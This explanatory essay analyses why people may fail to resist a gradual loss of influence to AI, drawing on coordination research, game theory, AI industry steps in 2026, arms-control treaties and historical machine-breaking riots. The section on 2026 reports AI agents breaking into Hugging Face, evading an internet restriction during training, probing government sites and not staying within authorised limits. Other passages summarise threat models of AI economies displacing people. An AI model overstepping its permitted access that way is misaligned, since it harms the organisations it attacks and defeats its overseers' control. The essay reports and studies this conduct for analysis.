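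Researchers can sometimes measure how much people hide their opinions. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used a list experiment to do this with students in Hong Kong. Students in one group see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Another group gets the same list without the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two averages shows how many agree with it. When asked directly, 22% of students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, compared with about 39% in the list experiment. But for three other opinions, including support for Hong Kong's independence, the two methods gave similar results. People therefore hide some controversial views and state others openly. Criticizing an AI system carries no legal risk in most democracies, though it may be awkward in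 an office whose managers are enthusiastic about it.

A confidential letter telling each of the official's colleagues that 60% of staff have doubts would correct their beliefs, but it wouldn't make the figure common knowledge. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because those present can see that everyone else is receiving the same message. An announcement at a staff meeting would work the same way.

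### How badly do people misjudge one another?

The largest measurement of such a misjudgment concerns climate change. The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed people in 125 countries with 92% of the world's population. *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), a summary from the University of Bonn, puts the total at 129,902, with about 1,000 in most countries. Interviewers telephoned people in high-income countries and visited them in low-income ones. They asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would.

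Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024) reports that 69% of people surveyed worldwide said they would contribute to fighting climate change, while the average guess was that 43% of their compatriots would. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness in every country, according to the study's website, IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. In 110 of the 125 countries, most people thought that fewer than half of their compatriots would contribute, although a majority was willing in 114.

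These answers may overstate the problem, because saying you would pay is easier than paying. If some respondents guessed how many people would actually pay, their low estimates may have been closer to the truth than the 69% figure. But Our World in Data also describes an American study that asked about support for policies rather than willingness to pay. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the climate policies, while Americans estimated that only 37% to 43% did.

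In *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*, Evans (2024) asked Andre and his colleagues why people underestimate this support. They suggested that the media had given too much attention to a small number of sceptics, and that people might see slow progress on climate change and wrongly conclude that others didn't care. If so, free riding and doubt can reinforce each other. Residents who stay out of a campaign because they hope others will run it look the same as residents who don't mind losing, so the few who would have joined a larger campaign may decide that there is no support for one.

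The survey didn't test whether correcting people's guesses would change what they did. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands usually made the final decision on whether their wives did. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though they could earn money by guessing correctly.

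The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their group. Afterwards, every participant chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who hadn't been told, 23% chose the service. The information raised that share by nine percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated support. Among these men, sign-ups rose from 21% to about a third.

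Three to five months later, the researchers called the men. Among those who were given no information, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. The information raised these figures by 10 and 5 percentage points. Wives of the informed men also appeared more likely to be employed, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

A second experiment used a real hiring process. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who received no extra information, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 points higher among those who first learned that 82% of young married men in a national sample supported women working outside the home. More of these women also turned up to do the job.

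Two checks make it less likely that the men were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which is also a concern with the climate survey. A list experiment in the national sample, which let men hide their individual answers, put support at 80%, almost the same as direct questioning. Men's guesses about what others truly believed were also very close to their guesses about what others would say. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, found largely the same underestimation. But the results were markedly different for questions about how women's employment affects their families, so a finding about one statement may not hold for a closely related one.

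Silence seems to matter a great deal. In another national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many men said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who rarely discussed it had very large misperceptions, while those who discussed it often had very small ones. Conversation may have corrected the men's beliefs, or men with accurate beliefs may have felt freer to talk.

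### The Hong Kong result

Cantoni and colleagues found that students became less likely to join a protest when they learned that more people were planning to go. They studied students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016, traditionally held on the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China. If doubt about others were the main obstacle to protest, this information should have made the students more likely to join.

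A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many other students in the study planned to. The researchers paid for accurate guesses. About 17% planned to march, and the average guess was 16%, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The table covers the 1,234 students who completed every stage.

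| Original guess | Students | Effect of the information on expected turnout | Share who marched without the information | Effect of the information on marching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 873 | +4.5 points | 3.5% | −2.1 points |
| Above 17% | 361 | −9.5 points | 0.9% | +6.4 points |

Students who learned that the march was more popular than they had thought were less likely to go, while those who learned that it was less popular were more likely to go. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes, because one person's participation takes the place of another's. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, people become more likely to join as others do.

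The percentages are based on small numbers. Only 37 of the 1,234 students said they had marched, including just one of the 113 who had guessed high and received no information. The fall among the low guessers was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The combined result was much stronger, and it is unlikely that the two groups moved in opposite directions, as free riding implies, by chance. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result either, since it would more likely have pushed students towards whatever they had just heard was popular.

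Free riding is only one of the explanations that Cantoni and colleagues consider. In its favour, students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even after accounting for their politics, as we would expect if marching is a sacrifice for others. But students also believed that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, so some may have stayed away out of fear when they expected a large crowd. Others may have wanted to show radical friends that they were committed, which is easier in a small march.

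The researchers don't claim that all protests work this way. Hong Kong in 2016 had a long-running movement and a government that tolerated marches, so a student could miss one and expect another next year. They think larger crowds are likely to encourage people to join a single, decisive uprising that will either topple a regime or be crushed. The same is likely where all protest is illegal, because a crackdown is then almost certain and a larger crowd reduces each person's risk.

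The Saudi and Hong Kong results are easier to reconcile if we ask who benefits from the act. A husband whose wife finds a job benefits from her wages whether or not his neighbours' wives work. His neighbours' approval makes his choice less embarrassing, and he gains nothing by letting them act in his place. A student who marches endures the heat and risks arrest, but shares any concession with everyone who stayed at home.

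Resistance to AI could take either form. An official who insists on reading every file before she signs it is much like the Saudi husbands, because she acts on her own judgment and mainly needs to know that her colleagues won't think her odd. A resident campaigning for a law that requires officials to read the files is closer to the Hong Kong students. Learning how many others agree should help the official, but it might either encourage the resident or persuade her that the campaign can succeed without her.

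Plans were a poor guide to behaviour, too. About 17% of the students intended to march, but only 3% did. The students had expected, on average, that more than 140,000 people across Hong Kong would turn out, but about 26,000 did. The researchers suggest that one reason was that the man due to lead the march announced that morning that he was withdrawing out of fear for his safety. He was a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had arrested and later released. Polls used to predict resistance are likely to show a similar gap between what people say and what they do.

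### A loss with no date and no single opponent

A gradual loss of influence worsens both free riding and doubt about whether others care, but the doubt better explains why resistance might never start. People can free ride only on an effort that exists or that they expect to exist. Before there is a campaign, a resident has no work to leave to others, and she is more concerned with whether anyone else minds.

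Free riding gets worse when a loss arrives in pieces. Suppose the residents lose their £500 in ten steps of £50 and have to fight each step separately. A resident who spends £20 to join a campaign can now expect only half a penny in return. The firm's incentive shrinks too. Each step is worth £200,000 to it, so cutting the campaign's chance of success by five percentage points is worth only £10,000, half what it costs. But if the firm can use one lobbying effort for all ten steps, it can again expect to gain £100,000. Residents who start a new campaign each time can't spread their costs this way, but a permanent organisation, such as a union or a consumer group, would let them.

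The effect on doubt is more severe. In the simple version of his model, Granovetter assumes that nobody who joins a riot leaves it. Suppose instead that the people in his first crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, each notice the problem in a different month and give up after a few weeks. The person with threshold 0, who needs no company, protests in March and has gone home by May. In June, the person with threshold 1 notices the problem but sees nobody protesting. The cascade never begins, even though everyone in this crowd would have joined if they had all been present at the same time.

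People are even more isolated when they have no single opponent. If one person complains to a bank, another to a hospital and a third to the benefits office, each institution receives one complaint, and the three might not think of their complaints as the same. And if people stop remarking on a change as it becomes familiar, as they did with unusual weather, they will have fewer of the conversations that were associated with accurate beliefs about others' opinions in Saudi Arabia. These are reasons to expect pluralistic ignorance about a slow loss of influence, but we would still need to measure it, because surveys about climate change or women's employment don't show how well people judge one another's opinions of AI.

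This is why focal events matter. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by picking whatever stands out. The two friends who went to different cathedrals would have met if one cathedral had been much more famous. Thousands of strangers can similarly use an anniversary, an election or a scandal to decide when to act and what to act about. They can also see how many others have come.

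A well-known date can help people gather, but turnout at Hong Kong's 1 July march has still varied widely. According to figures that Cantoni and colleagues gave their participants, 462,000 people marched in 2003 and only 17,000 in 2008. The date was equally well known in both years, but in 2003 the marchers also had a definite target, a national security bill that many saw as a threat to their civil liberties. The government withdrew the bill, and the chief executive eventually resigned. In 2012 up to 400,000 people marched in a year of protest against a compulsory "moral and national" school curriculum, and the government withdrew that too. Such concessions were not permanent. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and the territory's legislature passed its own in 2024.

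Regular dates also help because attending one protest can lead people to attend the next. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a protest. Students who went because of the incentive were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed.

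People worried about a gradual loss of influence would have to find or create such occasions. A law could require a city to hold a public vote before abolishing the last post with the power to overrule its benefits system, which would give residents a date, a place and a decision to oppose. An annual report that no official had overturned a refusal that year might also work, since yes-or-no figures made a gradual change look abrupt in the frozen lake experiment. An accident would attract more attention than either, but people might then organise around the accident rather than the loss of influence. If the system wrongly cut off a thousand claimants, the city could compensate them, repair the fault and leave officials with no more power than before.

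A focal event also does little to prevent free riding, and might increase it. Once a protest has a well-known date and a reputation for large crowds, a sympathiser can reasonably assume that it will go ahead without her. Organisers who have persuaded people that many others agree would then have to persuade them that they are still needed, perhaps by asking each person to bring a particular neighbour or do a job that nobody else has taken on.

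## Can companies and states hold back when each gains by going ahead?

The managers of the city that automated its benefits office may have believed that human officials should decide claims, but still replaced them because the national government sets every city's budget by what the cheapest one spends. If residents force the city to bring its officials back while its neighbours stay automated, it will run short of money. Similar pressure can lead companies and states to replace people even though each would prefer that nobody did.

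### Two rivals

Suppose two insurers employ people to decide claims, and each could replace them with a cheaper AI system. If both keep their staff, each gets a payoff of 3, which includes profit and anything else its managers care about. If only one automates, it cuts its prices, takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both automate, neither gains customers and both have lost experienced people, so each gets 2.

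| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 (rival gets 3) | 1 (rival gets 4) |
| **Go ahead** | 4 (rival gets 1) | 2 (rival gets 2) |

Whatever its rival does, an insurer gets 1 more by going ahead. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player form of free riding. Trust doesn't help, because an insurer that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by going ahead.

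Now suppose that going ahead alone brings only 2.5. An insurer that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back, since 3 is more than 2.5. If it expects its rival to go ahead, it will still go ahead, since 2 is more than 1. The insurers now face an assurance problem, like the deer hunters, and mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold back.

Each side still needs a good deal of trust in the other to hold back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back brings 3p + (1 − p) on average and going ahead brings 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only when p is above 2/3. More generally, if going ahead alone brings T instead of 2.5, p has to be above 1/(4 − T). At T = 2, a little more than an even chance is enough. At T = 3, the two choices are tied even if the rival is certain to hold back. Above 3, going ahead is better whatever the value of p,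 so a regulator who cut T from 4 to 3.1 would not change which choice is better.

The simplest way to lower the gain is a penalty. A fine of 1.5 for automating alone cuts the payoff from 4 to 2.5. If the regulator catches only half of those who do it, a fine of 3 has the same effect on average. If the 1.5 fine also applies when insurers automate together, each gets only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by holding back alone. Each insurer then has reason to hold back even if it doesn't trust the others, as long as it believes the regulator will collect.

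Verification can work without a fine. Suppose the numbers are averages over a year, and each insurer will automate as soon as it learns that the other has. If discovery takes three months, the first to automate gets 4 for one quarter and 2 for the other three, an average of 2.5. If it takes nine months, the average is 3.5 and the insurer gains by cheating. Discovery after three months also protects the insurer that kept its word, which averages 1.75 instead of 1. To be willing to hold back, an insurer then needs to see only a one in three chance that the other will too, down from two in three.

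A shared belief in danger is less reliable for getting both insurers to hold back. Suppose both think that a single faulty system could wreck confidence in the whole market, at an expected cost of 1.5 to each of them. Going ahead alone is then worth 2.5, as before. But the damage also reaches the insurer that held back, which gets −0.5, when it would have got 0.5 by going ahead too. Once one has gone ahead, the other can't prevent the damage by waiting, so each still has to trust the other to hold back. Both must also believe the danger is real. If one insurer thinks it is imaginary, that insurer still expects to gain 4 by going ahead alone, and the other has to plan for that.

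The dilemma in the table exists only if both companies do better when both keep their staff than when both automate. If automation made insurance so cheap that many more people bought it, both might get 3.5 by going ahead, and there would be no dilemma. The table also leaves out customers, who may be better off when competition pushes the insurers' payoffs from 3 to 2. That is one reason competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce or how fast to improve. Companies that wanted to hold back together might therefore need a government's permission.

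### Why waiting gets more expensive

In Critch and Russell's story of the production web, the payoffs change as more companies automate. They attribute the handover to two competitive pressures. Companies automate to work faster, and automated companies then prefer to trade with others that can keep up. Companies that insist on keeping people soon can't match their rivals' prices, and nearly all of them close or give in.

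The second pressure can hurt a company that has changed nothing. A builders' merchant may take a day to approve each order because a manager reads it first. Its customers don't mind when they also take a day to reply. But once eight in ten of them use purchasing software that compares offers in seconds, the merchant loses most of its sales before the manager reads any enquiries. In the table, this would lower the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff fell from 1 to 0, and the gain from going ahead alone stayed at 2.5, each company would need to be more than 80% sure that the other would hold back before holding back became the better choice.

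Eventually the automated companies in Critch and Russell's story can supply one another with materials, construction, power, freight and precision manufacturing. They then no longer need people as producers or consumers, so they have no economic reason to protect them. By that stage, even a successful shutdown would bring decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, whereas holding back at the start would have meant giving up some profit.

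This story shows that the steps are consistent, but not that they are likely. It assumes that robots can build and repair almost anything, and that owners or governments never insist on a human signature while they still can. Critch and Russell offer a partial precedent in the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation.

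Some of the pressure on companies to replace workers with AI comes from rules that governments could change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. A government that shifted some of these costs from human to automated work would reduce what companies gain by replacing people.

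They also describe how expecting to automate can itself push a company into doing so. An insurer that thinks it will automate claims work in five years has little reason to train new claims officers now, and young people have little reason to enter the job. After five years the insurer is short of staff and has to automate, even if the AI system is worse than the insurer had hoped.

### Competition between states

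A government can fine an insurer, but no higher authority can punish governments in the same way. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the general argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which discusses the view that technology shapes societies more than they shape it. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise him, people may be free locally and temporarily to make choices that leave them less competitive, but economic and military competition limits what can last on a large scale. Dafoe therefore thinks that both sides of the debate over technological determinism can be right, depending on the scale they are looking at. A village that refuses a machine has made a real choice, but there may be little sign of choice over a century among states that can conquer or outgrow one another.

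Morgan MacInnes and colleagues (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) apply this to how states treat their people. They argue that an apparently beneficial invention can reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Dafoe is a co-author, so the two works don't independently support each other.

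But competition has often been good for people. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI replaced those workers and soldiers, though, competition would favour states that didn't build schools or extend the vote.

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that over two hundred years states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals. The changes in the balance of power came before the changes in adoption, and government policies to speed up adoption were related to worries about growing competition. This supports the view that rivalry pushes states to adopt technology faster, but a state can adopt a technology such as railways sooner without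 handing over any decisions. An average over many technologies also can't show that restraint fails for every one of them.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only a few countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. The countries that held back would then have to deal with those economies from a weaker position.

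### What companies and governments did in 2026

The leading AI companies and two governments took several steps in 2026 that resemble holding back, but as of early October no law required any of them to continue.

| Step | Kind of restraint | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised pause policy, February | Conditional | Lack of a significant lead |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses, August | Unilateral | Each company's own decision |
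| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Unilateral | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Outside evaluators inside companies, September | Unilateral at Anthropic, then matched by OpenAI | Either company's withdrawal |
| White House accord, September | Joint and voluntary | Any signatory's withdrawal |
| US–China dialogue, September | Joint talks, with no agreed limit | Either government's withdrawal |

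Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a policy that took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the insurers' table, the old pledge meant accepting 1 if the rival went ahead, which the new policy avoids. But the new condition concerns Anthropic's lead, so a rival can't satisfy it by promising to hold back as well. If two companies with this policy were level, both would go ahead, even if each would have stopped if the other did.

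The pauses that summer fit the table less well, because companies stopped without waiting for anyone else. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

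OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the October release of a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

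A company can hold back alone when the danger falls mainly on itself. A model that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so releasing it first may be worth much less than 4. The August pauses were also short, and a few weeks' delay costs less than giving up a market. The pauses are good evidence that companies will stop to repair a fault, but weaker evidence about whether a company would give up a product that worked well and harmed only people's bargaining power.

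Some people inside the industry wanted restraint that didn't depend on each company's judgment of its own faults. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't commit their employers, but a public letter lets each company see that its rivals' staff share the concern. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal.

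ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Such verification could help the two insurers, since evaluators inside a company could notice within weeks that it had broken an agreement. But the companies had not yet agreed on a pace, so the evaluators had no limit to check, and an agreement among competitors might violate competition law.

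ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied the whole industry did not need to slow down. He gave Meta's own delay of a model as an example of caution. His view makes sense if each company can recognise a dangerous model and would suffer enough of the harm itself to stop, but it doesn't address harm that falls on others.

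One company outside an agreement can also undo it. Suppose a company will lose its market if any one of its five rivals goes ahead, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two in three that the insurers needed. To reach two in three, the company would have to be about 92% sure of each rival. A public refusal by a large company makes that level of confidence much harder to reach.

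Meta signed the White House accord on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could still make cheating easier to discover. But the commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, so a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

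The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the next exchange was due by November. Talks like these can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and they could build trust if both governments already preferred mutual restraint. Trump gave little sign of that preference when he said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If each government still expects to gain most by going ahead alone, learning more about the other's plans won't make either of them stop.

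### One treaty that worked and one that didn't

States have restrained technologies before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the world has since stopped making almost all CFCs.

The treaty lowered the gain from going ahead alone, like the change from 4 to 2.5 in the table. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so each new member left those countries with fewer trading partners. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made joining attractive once enough others had joined. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, which corresponds to raising the payoff for holding back. If the insurer left behind got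 1.5 instead of 1, it would need only an even chance that its rival would hold back too.

Cheating could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The discovery took years, but it didn't require access to any factory.

But the Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), quotes American government estimates that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $1,373 billion if it acted alone, or $3,575 billion if the treaty took effect. On those figures, the United States would have gained by holding back whatever other countries did, because the benefit came mainly from preventing skin cancers among its own people. Chemical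 companies could also sell the substitutes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

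Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the Soviet germ weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. But nobody could check that the promise was being kept, so it reassured nobody, and the doubt gave Soviet scientists a reason to continue. Attempts to add inspections to the treaty ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Most countries have apparently kept to the ban, though perhaps because few of them wanted such weapons.

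AI has something in common with both cases. The largest models are trained in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. These are hard to hide, so outsiders could perhaps check that developers kept to a limit on training. It is much harder to see what a data centre is computing, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons. Unlike CFCs, AI has no obvious substitute that would let companies give it up and keep their profits.

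### Would a slower pace protect human influence?

The companies' steps in 2026 dealt with safety and pace, which affect people's influence only indirectly. A company could accept evaluators, pass its audits and delay every dangerous model, and still sell insurers a system that replaces all their claims officers. Evaluators at an AI company also can't see what happens at the insurers, where people are losing the power to decide.

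Slower development would still give people time to notice what was happening, organise, and write rules while institutions still needed people. But the models that companies have already released would keep spreading during a pause, because many employers have yet to use them fully. If nobody wrote rules on how these models are used, people would have somewhat less influence at the end of the pause than at the start.

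Rules on how AI is used are harder to verify. Mowshowitz thinks they are also harder to coordinate than a halt to development, and he asks what would stop an AI system from getting a person to act as its front. He also doubts that human oversight would mean much if the overseers knew that they couldn't judge the decisions well and would lose their jobs for slowing things down. An inspector can count the signatures in an insurer's files, but to find out whether the people who signed had decided anything, she would need something closer to the experiment in which researchers varied an AI agent's recommendations.

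Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. This is most convincing for armies and businesses that sell abroad, and less so for courts and benefits offices. A country that keeps human judges will pay more for its courts, but its citizens can't take their cases to a cheaper country. The city in the opening example was under pressure only because the national government based the city's budget on the cheapest city's costs. The government could change that rule without other countries having to do the same.

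## What gave past resistance its force, and would automation remove it?

The government could change the rule that set the city's budget, but it would need a reason to listen to residents who asked it to. Many people who fought machines in the past had no vote and little money, yet some of them made employers or politicians give way. Their force came from different sources, and AI would weaken some more than others.

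### Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites were English textile workers famous for smashing machines in 1811 and 1812. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, they also sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials and industrialists. The attacks started in Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on frames, and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year.

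Breaking a knitting frame was often a way of bargaining. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that the Luddites around Nottingham attacked old frames as well as new ones because they wanted to pressure employers into paying better wages. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". An 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk helps explain why they needed to break frames. Knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm just by stopping work. But most firms rented frames to their knitters, and could find someone else to work an idle one. The clerk thought that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms.

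The government sent 12,000 troops, a larger force than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. By then the main wave of attacks had ended, partly because of the repression and partly, according to EBSCO, because the economy had improved.

Silence protected the Luddites for a while. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on them, although many small employers must have known who broke their frames. He takes this as a sign of wide sympathy, but fear may also have kept people quiet, since a proclamation in the name of "King Lud" threatened informers with death.

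The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, after farmers had bought machines to thresh their wheat. Threshing, which separates the grain from the husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Labourers burned barns and hayricks, demanded higher wages, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". In the second half of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities commuted most, but *Swing riots* reports that 19 people were executed, 481 were transported overseas and more than 700 were imprisoned.

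Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots or were just a convenient target. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which could distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil therefore got more machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' anger. These parishes also had more riots than others in 1830–32, but not before then.

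On this method, one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the simpler comparison gave about 0.4. The gap is so wide that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. One likely reason for the gap is that the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them.

The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes close to them. Labourers near a town could leave for another job more easily than those farther away. If AI replaced people in most kinds of work at once, as Kulveit and colleagues think it may, many more people would lose that option. We might then expect more unrest than past automation caused, which counts against the idea that people would accept their loss quietly.

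The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but Hobsbawm notes that threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He couldn't tell how much of this was the rioters' doing, since many farmers disliked the machines too and some left them outside for the crowd to destroy. The summary of a 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, went further, claiming that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades where people had rioted. Caprettini and Voth's 2020 article of the same name does not repeat this claim, so the claim is weak evidence.

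A strike would have achieved little in winter, when farmers with machines no longer needed labourers to thresh. The labourers' force came from arson and from their neighbours' reluctance to defend the machines. They also kept some bargaining power, because the machines did not change summer unemployment and farmers still needed labourers for the harvest.

### Who gained from the riots?

The Swing riots may have helped to widen the right to vote, though not for the rioters. At most 3% of English people could vote in 1830. The Whig party wanted a limited reform and the Tories opposed it, so the 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won, taking earlier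 results and other local differences into account.

Each additional nearby riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. The average constituency had 9.5 such riots, which implies an effect of about 4.5 points, or a third of the 13.7 points that reformers gained between the elections of 1830 and 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the gain to the riots, and some of their other methods gave much larger estimates. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831. Voters therefore seem to have reacted to nearby riots.

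Members of Parliament reacted differently. In March 1831, before the election, the House of Commons approved the principle of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later study of that vote by Aidt and Franck, found that the rural riots did not sway MPs. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful agitation had more. Most MPs did not live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why the riots worried them less than they worried the voters there.

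The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still had no vote. The Whigs had also been harder on the rioters than the previous government. University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* explains that the Whigs could count on public support for this because they were pressing for the political reforms that most people outside farming cared about. The labourers had frightened voters into supporting a reform that gave other people power. If people who lose their work to AI riot, frightened politicians may likewise make concessions to other groups instead.

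### Two recent contracts

In May 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers began a strike that lasted 148 days. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer. Studios also cannot treat AI-generated text as source material, which could have reduced a writer's pay. They cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on old scripts. It ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over AI again after less than three years, when studios had much better systems to turn to.

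The writers had leverage because studios could not get usable scripts elsewhere. Late-night shows stopped almost at once, and when actors began their own strike in July, most of the remaining productions stopped too. Copyright law also helped. The US Copyright Office had said that nobody could copyright a work generated entirely by AI, and a federal court agreed during the strike. A studio that replaced all its writers with AI might have been unable to stop rivals from copying its shows.

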